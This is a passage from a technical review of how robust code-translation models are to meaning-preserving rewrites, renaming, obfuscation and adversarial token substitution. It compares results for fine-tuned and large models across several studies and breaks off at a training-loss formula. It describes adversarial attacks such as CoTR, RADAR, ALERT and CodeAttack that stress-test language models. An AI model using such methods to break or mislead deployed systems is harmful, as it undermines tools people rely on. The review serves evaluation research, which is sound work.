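TransCoder-IR was steadier on compilation for three of the four changes and less steady on return values for three of the four. Part of the second result may be an artefact, because the return-value property applies only when both translations compile, and a model whose output compiles more often has more chances to violate it. The evidence that compiler representations reduce brittleness is therefore mixed at best.

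Eniser and colleagues also ran the tests with a beam of three, keeping all three translations of each program. The total number of violations for TransCoder's C++ fell from 8,663 to 1,035, which they take as confirmation that a larger beam improves translations. But with three translations each of two programs, they report a violation only if all nine combinations break the property. This best-case scoring would lower the count even if the most likely translation were no better than before.

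The properties can also help a user get a good translation of a particular program. Eniser and colleagues translate the program, count the violated properties, change the sampling temperature slightly and try again, keeping the best result. Over 20 rounds, the number of programs with no violations rose from 66 to 84 out of 100 for TransCoder and from 71 to 83 for DOBF. A translation with no violations can still be faulty, since the properties cover only what their writers thought to check.

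Comparing the translations of two equivalent programs misses any mistake the translator makes in both. Papaleo, Guglielmo and Denaro (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Transpilers via Mutation Consistency of Programs*, illustrate this with a rule-based translator that reverses the order of every list of named values, so that a traffic light goes from red to yellow to green. Every equivalent rewrite of the controller is translated with the same fault, so all the translations agree. They propose making a small change that alters the program, such as adding a new value at the start of the list, and checking that it appears at the start of the list in the output. This suits translators with predictable output, but a neural model may reasonably restructure the code, so a difference in the text is weak evidence that the translation is wrong.

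## What the tests found for fine-tuned models

In 2023, three studies measured how much worse fine-tuned translation models perform when the form of the source program changes. They tested overlapping sets of models, nearly all from 2020 to 2022, but used different languages, changes and scores. Only Yang and colleagues ran the translations on test cases, so their CoTR results are the best evidence of the three.

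### Java and Python under the CoTR rules

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on the same 2,600 parallel pairs with the same settings, and tested each on the same 200 programs. Two of the models have not been described yet. ContraBERT is an encoder whose pre-training teaches it to represent variants of the same program similarly, a technique called contrastive learning. CodeGPT-adapter is a version of CodeGPT that was trained on English text before code. All figures in the table are percentages.

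| Model | Kind | Java to Python: Pass@1 | RP@1 | RD@1 | Python to Java: Pass@1 | RP@1 | RD@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | encoder-decoder | 76.0 | 60.0 | 21.1 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 14.3 |
| NatGen | encoder-decoder | 73.5 | 59.5 | 19.0 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 15.5 |
| PLBART | encoder-decoder | 70.0 | 47.0 | 32.9 | 22.5 | 17.0 | 24.4 |
| UniXcoder | encoder-decoder | 64.0 | 52.5 | 18.0 | 58.0 | 40.5 | 30.2 |
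| CodeGPT-adapter | decoder only | 67.0 | 45.5 | 32.1 | 57.0 | 40.0 | 29.8 |
| CodeGen | decoder only | 59.5 | 45.0 | 24.4 | 51.5 | 37.5 | 27.2 |
| CodeGPT | decoder only | 57.5 | 36.0 | 37.4 | 49.5 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT | encoder, new decoder | 43.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 36.5 | 26.0 | 28.8 |
| CodeBERT | encoder, new decoder | 40.5 | 24.5 | 39.5 | 29.5 | 15.5 | 47.5 |
| ContraBERT | encoder, new decoder | 38.0 | 22.5 | 40.8 | 29.5 | 18.5 | 37.3 |

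The journal article gives CodeBERT's robust pass from Python to Java as 14.5% in one place and 15.5% in another. The 14.5% figure needs correcting, because it would give a robust drop of 50.85%, while the reported drop of 47.46% matches 15.5%.

Every model lost correct translations in both directions. The encoder-decoder models lost 14% to 33% of them, the decoder-only models 24% to 37%, and the encoders with a new decoder 29% to 47%. These ranges overlap, and a model's rank can change with the direction. UniXcoder had the smallest robust drop of all ten models from Java to Python, but from Python to Java it lost a larger share than any decoder-only model.

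PLBART passed 70% of the tests when translating Java to Python but only 22.5% when translating Python to Java. Only 37% of the Java it wrote was free of errors that would stop it from running, such as syntax and type errors, compared with 84% for CodeT5. Its robust drop from Python to Java is therefore based on only 45 programs.

### Renaming compared with restructuring

Yang and colleagues also attacked the ten models with RADAR and ALERT, which change names and leave the syntax alone, and with a combination of all three methods. Adding up their results by kind of model, over both directions, gives the share of correct translations that each attack destroyed:

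| Kind of model | Correct originals | RADAR | ALERT | CoTR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder (4 models) | 1,010 | 12% | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Decoder only (3 models) | 684 | 12% | 12% | 30% | 38% |
| Encoder, new decoder (3 models) | 434 | 37% | 29% | 39% | 55% |

CoTR reduced translation performance more than either renaming method in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and direction. CoTR tries at most 15 rewrites of a program, while ALERT uses a greedy search and a genetic algorithm, which usually try many more candidates, so CoTR's larger effect probably did not come from making more attempts.

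RADAR did the most damage in the three exceptions. Two involve GraphCodeBERT, where RADAR broke five more translations than CoTR from Java to Python and three more from Python to Java, differences too small to mean much. The third is PLBART from Python to Java, where RADAR broke 22 of the 45 correct translations, ALERT 21 and CoTR 11. The gap between RADAR and CoTR is large here, but PLBART produced few correct Java translations to begin with.

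In the pooled results, models with a pre-trained decoder lost about one correct translation in eight after renaming, whether or not they also had an encoder. Models whose decoder was not pre-trained lost about one in three. Restructuring the code hurt all the models, and it hurt decoder-only models more than encoder-decoder models. The combined attack broke more translations than any single method, so renaming and restructuring must break partly different programs.

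Some of the performance drops under RADAR's renaming may not come from translation errors. If RADAR misspells a function's name and the model corrects the spelling in its translation, a test that calls the misspelt name will fail even if the program is otherwise correct. Yang and colleagues do not describe how their tests handled this.

### Java and C#

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the CodeXGLUE pairs and scored them by BLEU and exact match, averaged over the two directions. The BLEU scores were:

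| Model | Unchanged | Depth-first order | Breadth-first order | Deleted subtree | New signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 81.95 | 8.70 | 11.94 | 47.69 | 78.08 |
| PLBART | 80.69 | 3.36 | 1.76 | 10.53 | 60.05 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 76.61 | 9.33 | 15.83 | 42.54 | 73.53 |
| UniXcoder | 76.59 | 25.47 | 23.84 | 37.59 | 72.26 |

The large drops in the two reordering columns are weak evidence of brittleness, because a scrambled list of tokens is no longer a program. Chen and colleagues found that the models sometimes returned an empty string for such input, which explains why PLBART's exact matches fell from 64.8% to 0.35% in depth-first order. UniXcoder kept the most performance. Chen and colleagues credit the syntax trees in its pre-training, which is plausible because UniXcoder had already processed code in an order other than that of the source text.

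In the deleted-subtree column, PLBART's BLEU fell from 80.69 to 10.53, while the other three models kept about half of theirs. This is surprising because PLBART was pre-trained to repair damaged code. Evidently, a model can lose the ability to do a task it was pre-trained on after fine-tuning on something else.

Of the changes tested, only the signature change, which in practice replaces the function's name, can preserve behaviour. Under this change, GraphCodeBERT lost 4% of its BLEU score, CodeT5 5%, UniXcoder 6% and PLBART 26%. Chen and colleagues conclude that CodeT5 is especially resistant, and say the likely reason is its "pre-training with dataflow information". But GraphCodeBERT, not CodeT5, was pre-trained with data flow, and CodeT5 scored highest after the change only because it had started with the highest score.

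GraphCodeBERT's small drop in BLEU also conflicts with the CoTR results, where the model was among the most fragile under renaming. The metric may explain some of the conflict, because a translation with one fatal error keeps most of its BLEU score. The training data may explain more. CodeXGLUE has four times as many pairs as Yang and colleagues used, and Java and C# are so alike that a new decoder can learn to copy much of its input, including the new name of a renamed function.

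Jha and Reddy's CodeAttack, which replaces the tokens with the most influence on the output, gave these results on the same dataset:

| Direction | Model | CodeBLEU before | CodeBLEU after | Tokens changed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# to Java | CodeT5 | 73.99 | 61.72 | 2.55 |
| C# to Java | CodeBERT | 71.16 | 54.14 | 1.68 |
| C# to Java | GraphCodeBERT | 66.80 | 38.81 | 1.64 |
| Java to C# | CodeT5 | 87.03 | 66.97 | 2.03 |
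| Java to C# | CodeBERT | 83.48 | 66.98 | 1.66 |
| Java to C# | GraphCodeBERT | 82.40 | 58.88 | 1.64 |

The attack reached its target drop in score on 89% to 98% of the programs by changing two or three tokens. Jha and Reddy describe CodeT5 as the most robust of the three models and GraphCodeBERT as the most vulnerable. GraphCodeBERT's score fell the most in both directions, but CodeT5's fell the least only from C# to Java. From Java to C#, CodeT5 lost 20 points and CodeBERT lost 16.5. Since the attack stops once the score has fallen far enough, the number of changed tokens is probably a better guide to robustness, and CodeT5 required the most changes in both directions.

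Jha and Reddy attribute the ranking to pre-training. CodeT5 was pre-trained to restore hidden identifiers, so a changed name should disturb it less. GraphCodeBERT was pre-trained to predict how identifiers relate to each other, and CodeAttack disrupts those relations. GraphCodeBERT's drop in performance therefore seems partly reasonable. CodeAttack can change one occurrence of a variable and leave the others, which cuts the link between the variable's uses, and a model that tracks data flow should respond to that. Many of the altered programs were also syntactically incorrect, so the results reflect both brittleness and reasonable responses to broken programs.

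### Architecture, pre-training and accuracy

In the 2023 preprint of the CoTR study, Yang and colleagues observe that encoder-decoder models did best even though all ten models were similar in size. They suggest that CodeBERT and its relatives did worse because their decoders started from random values, without pre-training.

UniXcoder and CodeBERT both have a pre-trained stack of about 125 million parameters, but UniXcoder's had already been trained to generate code, whereas CodeBERT was given a new decoder. Over both directions, UniXcoder lost 24% of its correct translations under CoTR and CodeBERT lost 43%. CodeBERT's decoder had to learn both Python and how to translate into it from 2,600 pairs, which contain only about 250,000 Python tokens at an average of 95 per program. With so little data, a decoder may do best by memorising which source token usually goes with which target token,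 and such a mapping fails as soon as the source tokens change.

The lack of a separate encoder is a less convincing cause. The small decoder-only models did lose more than the encoder-decoder models under restructuring. One possible reason is that they process the source program in one direction, so the vectors for a loop header can't include information about an increment at the end of the body. But the journal version adds two much larger decoder-only models fine-tuned on the same pairs, CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion), and they lost only 11% to 16%. More parameters and more pre-training can therefore outweigh any handicap from the design.

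Differences in accuracy complicate every comparison between architectures. Across the ten smaller models, the correlation between Pass@1 and the robust drop is −0.79 from Java to Python and −0.67 from Python to Java, so the better translators also tended to lose a smaller share of their correct translations. Better translators may depend less on the form of the input, or weaker ones may have more programs that they only narrowly translate correctly, so that almost any edit causes an error. Yang and colleagues could separate these explanations by comparing models only on programs that all of them translated correctly, but they report only totals, not results for each program.

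The link between accuracy and robustness may also be specific to this task. Wu and colleagues tested six large models and a fine-tuned UniXcoder on detecting security flaws in C and C++ functions, and found little correlation between robustness and accuracy on unchanged code.

NatGen is the most useful comparison because it is the same size as CodeT5 and differs mainly in its extra pre-training on artificially awkward code. Over both directions, NatGen lost 50 of 289 correct translations (17%) to CoTR and CodeT5 lost 52 of 292 (18%), even though Yang and colleagues cite NatGen as a source for all four CoTR rules. NatGen did better against renaming, losing 4% to RADAR and 6% to ALERT, while CodeT5 lost 9% and 11%. Yang and colleagues conclude that this kind of pre-training helps against changed names but does less against changed syntax.

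Their evidence for contrastive learning is weaker. They write that ContraBERT had a smaller robust drop than GraphCodeBERT, but this is true only from Java to Python (40.8% versus 43.0%). From Python to Java, ContraBERT's drop was larger (37.3% versus 28.8%).

### Do the models rely on names?

Attention weights offer one way to study what a model relies on. Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022), in *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT to translate Java into C#. For each token the decoder produced, they recorded how its cross-attention was spread over the source tokens in each of the six decoder layers. They then summed the weights by token type and divided each sum by the number of tokens of that type.

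The models attended most to the function's name and parameters when summarising code in English, but attended more to tokens that belong to the programming language when translating it. This shift was stronger in GraphCodeBERT than in CodeBERT. It agrees with the CoTR results, in which restructuring did more harm than renaming. It also makes sense because a translation has to reproduce every statement, while a summary can often be guessed from the function's name.

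However, the categories don't separate names from syntax cleanly. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues count the names of called methods and types as structure, although programmers choose many of these names. Operators, brackets and constants fall into a remainder category that contains 57% of the source tokens, and several of the CoTR rules change operators. Attention weights also show only where the decoder takes information from, not whether the output would change if a token changed.

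Studies of attention inside the encoder disagree about identifiers. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) reports that CodeBERT gives high weights to Java keywords, especially `public`, `private` and `static`, and lower weights to `if` and `switch`. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) reports that BERT attends most to identifiers, and that identifiers attend mostly to themselves and least to data types. BERT was pre-trained on English text, which may explain the difference. Low attention to `if` would be consistent with a model mishandling swapped branches, but neither study tested translation.

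Probing gives more direct evidence about what the encoder represents. Researchers train a small classifier to predict a property of the program from the hidden states, and if it succeeds, the states contain that information. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) summarises earlier probes, which found that syntax is broadly recoverable but that the recovery of control and data dependencies varies between models. One probe recovered the links between syntax and identifiers poorly. Translating a `while` loop depends on such links, because the model has to connect the `i` in the condition with the `i` that the last line of the body increases.

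The task matters too. Li, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*, applied about 25 kinds of rewrite per language to Java and Python functions. They then measured how much Transformers lost at completing code, summarising it, and finding the function that matches an English query. For the search task on Java, they obtained these losses in the ranking score:

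| Type of rewrite | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | `for` loop to `while` loop, swapped branches | 0.5% |
| Statements | `x += 1` to `x = x + 1`, `x < y` to `y > x` | none (0.3% gain) |
| Insertions and deletions | unrelated code or comments | 27% |
| Names | variables to `var1`, `var2` | 42% |

These are the same kinds of syntactic change that CoTR makes, but they barely affected the search models, while renaming greatly reduced their performance. Part of the contrast with CoTR comes from the scoring. Li and colleagues averaged the results over all functions that a rewrite applied to, while CoTR keeps the worst result from up to 15 rewrites. The tasks also need different information. A query such as "sum of raised elements" matches the names in a function, and the choice of loop hardly affects the match. In translation, one mishandled increment makes the program fail its tests.

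Li and colleagues also found that the way a model encodes positions affects how much performance it loses when code is changed. Some Transformers give each token an absolute position, and others use the distance between two tokens. Using distances reduced the performance loss from inserted and deleted code from 10.6% to 5.4% in Java completion and from 12.5% to 3.7% in Python. For loop changes and other block rewrites, the choice made almost no difference. CodeT5 and NatGen use distances and CodeBERT uses absolute positions, but this difference can hardly explain why CoTR's exchanges hurt CodeBERT more.

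### Training data and damage per rule

The training set is a third possible cause of this sensitivity, besides architecture and names. A set of 2,600 fine-tuning pairs may contain too few `while` loops or reversed comparisons for a model to learn to translate them. None of the three studies measured robustness at different training set sizes, so the effect of size alone is unknown.

*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) provides better evidence that variety matters. It describes encoders that learned from rewritten programs during pre-training. On test programs that had gone through six kinds of rewrite in a row, these encoders beat GraphCodeBERT by up to 7.7% at classifying programs and their baselines by up to 22.2% at detecting clones, which are pieces of code that do the same thing. The gains extended to C++, although none of the rewritten programs in pre-training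 were in that language. Training had covered each of the six rewrites separately, so the test measured performance on new combinations of familiar rewrites.

Those tasks need no decoder, which may be why the benefit appeared there and not in NatGen's CoTR results. In clone detection, an encoder that represents a `for` loop and a `while` loop alike solves most of the problem. In translation, the decoder must still write a correct program from that representation, and fine-tuning on pairs in the usual form can undo what the model learned in pre-training. When Yang and colleagues added rewritten pairs to the training data, PLBART's Pass@1 from Python to Java rose from 22.5% to 44%, so at least some of its failure came from the training data rather than its design.

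Yang and colleagues don't report how much damage each of the four rules did, so it is unclear whether loops are the main problem. They published two failures, one after a loop exchange and one after a condition exchange, which isn't enough to show which is more common. The rewrites that the search keeps may also combine several rules. Testing each rule separately would take at most 608 more translations for CodeT5, four for each of the 152 programs that it translated correctly from Java to Python.

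The published scores also omit how many programs each rule could change. A rule that breaks 15 of the 190 programs it applies to does more total damage than one that breaks 10 of 20, but a program containing the second rule's construct is far more likely to break. An organisation whose old code is full of `while` loops would need to know the failure rate among programs that contain them, and nobody has published that for these models.

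## What the tests found for large general-purpose models

The fine-tuned models learned from only a few thousand parallel pairs, so limited training data could explain much of their brittleness. A large general-purpose model has trained on far more code in far more styles. If limited data were the only cause, such a model should lose few correct translations when a program's form changes.

### GPT-3.5 and CodeGeeX

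The first figures are from 2023, when Yang and colleagues tested the CoTR rewrites on two models without fine-tuning them. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and CodeGeeX, a code model with more than 10 billion parameters.

| Model | Direction | Pass@1 | RP@1 | RD@1 | Correct translations lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Java to Python | 87.5% | 80.5% | 8.0% | 14 of 175 |
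| GPT-3.5-turbo | Python to Java | 79.5% | 56.0% | 29.6% | 47 of 159 |
| CodeGeeX | Java to Python | 36.5% | 15.0% | 58.9% | 43 of 73 |
| CodeGeeX | Python to Java | 30.5% | 19.0% | 37.7% | 23 of 61 |

GPT-3.5 translated more of the original programs correctly than any of the ten fine-tuned models. But from Python to Java, its robust pass rate was 56%, below the 60% of CodeT5 and NatGen, which have 223 million parameters each. From Java to Python, CodeGeeX lost a larger share of its correct translations than any of the ten, so size alone did not make a model robust.

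Part of GPT-3.5's loss may be due to chance, because commercial models usually sample their output and a worst-case search counts random failures as brittleness. With 15 rewrites per program, a model that translates each version correctly 97.7% of the time would show a robust drop of about 30%, as large as GPT-3.5's from Python to Java.

### Six models from 2024 and 2025

In December 2025, Wu and colleagues tested six newer models on 200 of the CoTR programs. They tried five kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to think step by step, a request to explain the code first, and prompts with one or four worked examples. The table shows results averaged over all five. o3, Gemini and Qwen3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

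| Model | Reasoning | Java to Python: Pass@1 | RD@1 | Python to Java: Pass@1 | RD@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 89.1% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no | 86.2% | 7.8% | 80.3% | 6.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | no | 82.4% | 7.8% | 74.6% | 6.6% |
| o3 | yes | 88.9% | 11.8% | 82.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 85.2% | 13.3% | 79.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | 88.0% | 13.1% | 55.8% | 38.3% |

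Eleven of the twelve robust drops for the large models are between 6% and 13%, while the ten fine-tuned models lost between 14% and 47%. Wu and colleagues conclude that large models are more robust to these rewrites.

The reasoning models lost a larger share than the other three in both directions. Wu and colleagues infer that reasoning doesn't necessarily help against rewrites that preserve meaning. Sampling could have added to o3's losses, because o3 can't run at temperature zero, but Gemini and Qwen3 ran at zero. The gap is about 10 programs out of 175, so it is only suggestive.

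Qwen3's result from Python to Java mostly reflects errors in output format. The test program required a single static Java method with no class around it, and the prompt specified this. Qwen3 often didn't follow the instruction, though worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. A programmer could fix such output in seconds, but the tests count it as a wrong translation. If Qwen3 follows the format for the original program but not for the rewritten one, the score counts this as brittleness even when the translated logic is correct.

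Averaging probably inflates Qwen3's figure further. Its average Pass@1 and robust pass (38.4%) imply a drop of 31%, but Wu and colleagues report 38%, as would be expected if they averaged the five prompts' separate drops. For example, if one prompt takes a model from 90% to 85% and another takes it from 20% to 5%, the average score falls from 55% to 45%, a relative drop of 18%, but the average of the two relative drops is 40%. A prompt that rarely produces the right format can therefore have a large effect on the reported figure.

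Wu and colleagues also used Chen and colleagues' altered Java and C# programs, some of which list a program's tokens in the wrong order. The reasoning models did better on these. With the tokens in breadth-first order, o3 and Qwen3 lost 46% of their BLEU score and Gemini lost 54%, while the other three lost between 61% and 69%. The fine-tuned models lost 83% on average. A model that reasons first could plausibly restore the order before translating.

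The percentages only weakly support that idea because the models started from very different scores. On unchanged programs, o3 had a BLEU of 17 and GPT-4o had 29, while the fine-tuned models, which had learned the style of the references, averaged 79. After the breadth-first scrambling, all of them scored between 7 and 14. The fine-tuned average fell by the largest percentage, but at 13.3 it was still slightly above the best large model's score.

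### Fixed rewrites against a search

The comparison on the CoTR programs has a more serious problem. CoTR's search looks for a rewrite that breaks the particular model under test. Wu and colleagues write that they took all their rewrites from the released benchmark datasets and copied the older models' scores from the original papers. Apparently, each large model translated one prepared rewrite per program, while each fine-tuned model was tested on up to 15 and scored on its worst result.

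This difference could account for the whole gap. If a model fails on a random 2% of rewrites, its robust drop is 2% when each program is rewritten once and 26%, more than CodeT5 lost, when a search tries 15 rewrites per program. Real failures cluster in certain programs, so a search would raise the drop by less. GPT-4o lost 5.8% with prepared rewrites and would probably lose between 6% and about 60% in a full search. Running that search from Java to Python would take at most 2,670 more translations, 15 for each of the roughly 178 programs that GPT-4o translates correctly.

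Only a few results come from a like-for-like search, including the drop of 11% to 16% for fine-tuned CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. GPT-3.5 did better than CodeT5 in one direction and worse in the other. These results suggest that scale reduces brittleness, but by less than the 2025 comparison implies.

### Translating obfuscated programs

Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, tested harsher changes. Companies sometimes obfuscate their programs, rewriting them to be hard to read without changing what they do. An organisation may later have to maintain or port such code without the original.

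Wen and colleagues used 164 short problems from HumanEval, with solutions in C++, Go, Java and JavaScript, and asked seven models to translate them into Python. They changed each program in five ways:

- replacing names with `v0`, `v1` and so on
- replacing names with random strings
- inserting branches that never run
- stripping comments and layout
- applying CodeCipher, a method that learns which changes to tokens make code hard for a language model to interpret.

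Each model translated the original programs and the obfuscated ones. In a third run, it first restored the obfuscated code to a readable form and then translated the result. The figures are Pass@1.

| Model | Original | Obfuscated | Restored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
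| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9% | 67.2% | 56.5% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% |

The two best translators' scores barely changed when the code was obfuscated. According to the paper's text, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored slightly lower than on the original code, but the table shows it 2.2 points higher. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B lost 12 points, or a sixth of its correct translations. Wen and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters most, and that the source language and obfuscation method have smaller effects.

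DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B scored 13 points higher on obfuscated code, even though such code is harder to translate. The limit of 2,500 tokens on each answer may be the cause, because a reasoning model can reach it before writing any code, and a change in the input may shorten or lengthen its reasoning. CodeLlama-70B did far worse than the version with a tenth of its parameters, which also looks like a problem with the form of the answers. Wen and colleagues suspect that it scored poorly because it tends to offer several solutions with explanations, while the scoring expects only code.

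These scores are averages over the five methods, so the robust pass rate, which counts only programs that pass under all five, would be lower. The average score on the original code also works out to about 65% from the table by model but about 57% from the table by language, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

On the Java programs, dead branches did the least harm of the five methods. But in an example from Ludwig and colleagues, irrelevant code may have caused an error in a longer program. This was the neuron simulation whose translation lacked a line of the update step. Before the model translated it, a rewrite had added two unused variables just before the line `ref_time -= dt;`, which counts down the period in which a neuron can't fire again. The model, a 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama with extra training in this kind of translation, correctly removed the unused variables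 but also dropped the countdown. If it keeps the line when it translates the unmodified code, this is a clear case of brittleness.

### Did the models read the code?

Another possible explanation for Wen and colleagues' results is that the models did not need the source program. HumanEval's problems and their Python solutions have been public since 2021, so any of the seven models may have trained on the functions it was supposed to produce.

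Wen and colleagues gave the models the full source program, "including the prompt and reference implementation when available". In HumanEval, the prompt describes in words what the function should do. A model could write the Python function from this description without translating the code, in which case obfuscating the code would make little difference. The instructions also specified the name of the Python function. In the running example, the name `sum_raised` would be a good hint even if every name in the Java code were gone.

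One of the five methods, stripping comments, partly tests this explanation. If it also removed the description, the models should have done much worse, but they averaged 56.6% on the stripped Java programs, compared with 54.1% on the originals. However, the instructions still included the function's name, which might be enough for a model that had memorised the solution.

A better test would use new problems, or would change what the source program does without changing its description. Suppose the comment above `sumRaised` said that small elements are raised to `t`, but the code had been edited to cap large ones instead. The translation should also cap large elements. A model that raised small elements instead would be writing from the description, and its high score on obfuscated code would be weak evidence that it can translate.

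### Restoring the code before translating it

Six of the seven models did worse when they cleaned up obfuscated code before translating it. The exception, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, gained 2.2 points.

Restoration sometimes helps. In one case, obfuscation had renamed the variables `low`, `high` and `mid` in a Java binary search to `a`, `b` and `c`, and GPT-4.1 translated the loop condition incorrectly. After GPT-4.1 restored the names, its translation was correct. But a model can also introduce bugs while restoring code. When one of the weaker models restored a Java function that adds up an array, it changed the loop's limit from `arr.length` to `arr.length - 1`, so any faithful translation of the restored version leaves out the last element.

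Wen and colleagues describe this trade-off with two rates. The rescue rate is the share of programs that restoration fixed, out of those a model translated correctly in their original form but incorrectly when obfuscated. The degradation rate is the share that restoration broke, out of those the model translated correctly both times. For GPT-4.1, the rescue rate is 69.8% and the degradation rate is 8.4%. Wen and colleagues report the difference, +61.4 points, as the net effect.

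That figure is misleading, because GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. The two rates apply to groups of very different sizes, since a good translator succeeds on most programs. Out of 1,000 obfuscated programs, GPT-4.1 failed on about 100, so restoration could fix at most 70. It succeeded on about 900, and losing 8.4% of those would mean about 75 new failures.

Each model restored its own input, so a weak model was at a disadvantage in both restoring the code and translating it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model or a conventional tool might restore code more reliably. They suggest translating the obfuscated code directly and restoring it only if the translation fails a test.

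### Names as cues in translation

There is limited evidence on how identifier names affect translation by large models, and most of it shows small effects. Chakraborty, Ghosh and Gupta (2025), in *LLM Based Long Code Translation using Identifier Replacement*, replaced long names with placeholders such as `id_1`, had a model translate the shortened program, and put the original names back. They wanted to save tokens, but the method also shows how well models translate without descriptive names.

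Chakraborty and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Mixtral and CodeLlama on programs of at least 2,000 tokens. In the two largest groups, 1,717 C++ programs and 577 Java programs, the share of correct translations changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 percentage points. They report larger gains for C and Python, but those groups had only 20 and 37 programs. The models translated few of these long programs correctly, at most 21% in the two large groups, so accuracy had little room to fall.

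Wen and colleagues' Java results agree. The seven models averaged 54.1% on the original code and 58.2% after obfuscation replaced the names with `v0`, `v1` and so on, so the renaming did not lower their average.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Replacing the function's name with a random word in Java and C# programs lowered the fine-tuned models' BLEU scores by 10% on average, and the large models' scores by between 10% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 29% (o3). Wu and colleagues describe this as a weakness of large models. But a model also loses BLEU if it gives the function a more fitting name in an otherwise perfect translation, and nobody ran these translations to check whether they were correct.

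### Names as cues in other tasks

Outside translation, large models depend on the names in code. In output prediction, a common test, a model reads a function and an input and predicts what the function returns. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found that replacing the names lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 76.1% on one set of programs and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. The effect on summaries of whole classes was larger, with GPT-4o's score falling from 87.3 to 58.7. GPT-4o recognised one program as a Minesweeper game when its names were intact, but without them it described the code line by line and never mentioned a game. On contest programs, where names are usually a letter or two, its score for summaries fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

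*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) gives an example of how a model can use names as a shortcut. Asked for the output of a function called `binomialCoefficient`, a model recognised the name and applied the formula. When the name was removed and dead code surrounded the calculation, the model traced the program step by step and still reached the right answer, though tracing leaves more room for error. Combining several kinds of obfuscation lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points across four models and two sets of Java programs.

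Misleading names seem to hurt performance more than meaningless ones. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked small open models to predict the outputs of 20 short functions. Meaningless names changed the accuracy of the two strongest models by a point or less, while misleading names lowered it by 11 to 12 points. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that when a function was given names from an unrelated program, models often described what the names suggested. The effect remained after prompt changes and fine-tuning, but the models tested are now old.

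*Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested whether models could recognise which algorithm a piece of code implements. Replacing names with random ones reduced recall by 4 to 5 points but improved precision, probably because a method called `sort` no longer misled the model when it didn't contain the sorting algorithm in question.

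How far these findings apply to translation depends on whether the model needs the names. As a control, Shen and colleagues had models infer a variable's type from code that already determined it. Names mattered less in this task than in the others. Most translation is similar, because the statements themselves usually determine the target code.

Types are the main exception. A Python parameter called `words` is probably a list of strings, and a Java translation has to declare that type. If the parameter is called `v0`, the model must work out its type from how the function uses it. Wen and colleagues translated only into Python, which doesn't require type declarations, so their results don't cover translation from Python into a language like Java, where names should matter most.

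A correct translation can also keep a wrong name. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed obfuscated code and kept names that were plausible but wrong. A translator that does the same can pass every test case and still leave names that could mislead the next programmer.

### Newer models

No published study seems to have tested how well the frontier models of 2026 translate code that has been rewritten without changing its meaning. The closest evidence is in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), which tests whether models can predict a program's output. The table gives accuracy on a public set of short functions, before and after two kinds of change.

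| Model | Original | Rewritten | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same score on the original programs, but GPT-5.2 lost about 23 points under both changes and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most 3.5. Even the much smaller GPT-5 Nano was less affected than GPT-5.2. At least on this task, a strong model's accuracy on familiar code is a poor predictor of its sensitivity to changes of form. Memorised answers could explain part of GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on the originals, since the functions are public and a rewrite makes them harder to recall.

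The losses in translation could be smaller, because a translator doesn't have to work out what the program computes for a particular input. They could also depend on the software around the model. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes tests of agents, systems that let a model edit files and run commands over many steps. The agents had to fix reported bugs in rewritten code repositories. The tests covered 54 tasks and four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, each run in two agent programs. A model that was robust in one agent program or codebase could be the most brittle in another.

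## Training and preprocessing that reduce brittleness

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the NLL on source programs as originally written, so the loss does not depend on how the model translates rewritten versions of them. Most remedies change the training to account for these versions, while others leave the model unchanged and modify the program before translation.

### Adding rewritten pairs to the average

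Data augmentation adds rewritten programs to the training set. With *N* original pairs and *M* rewritten ones, the loss becomes:

```
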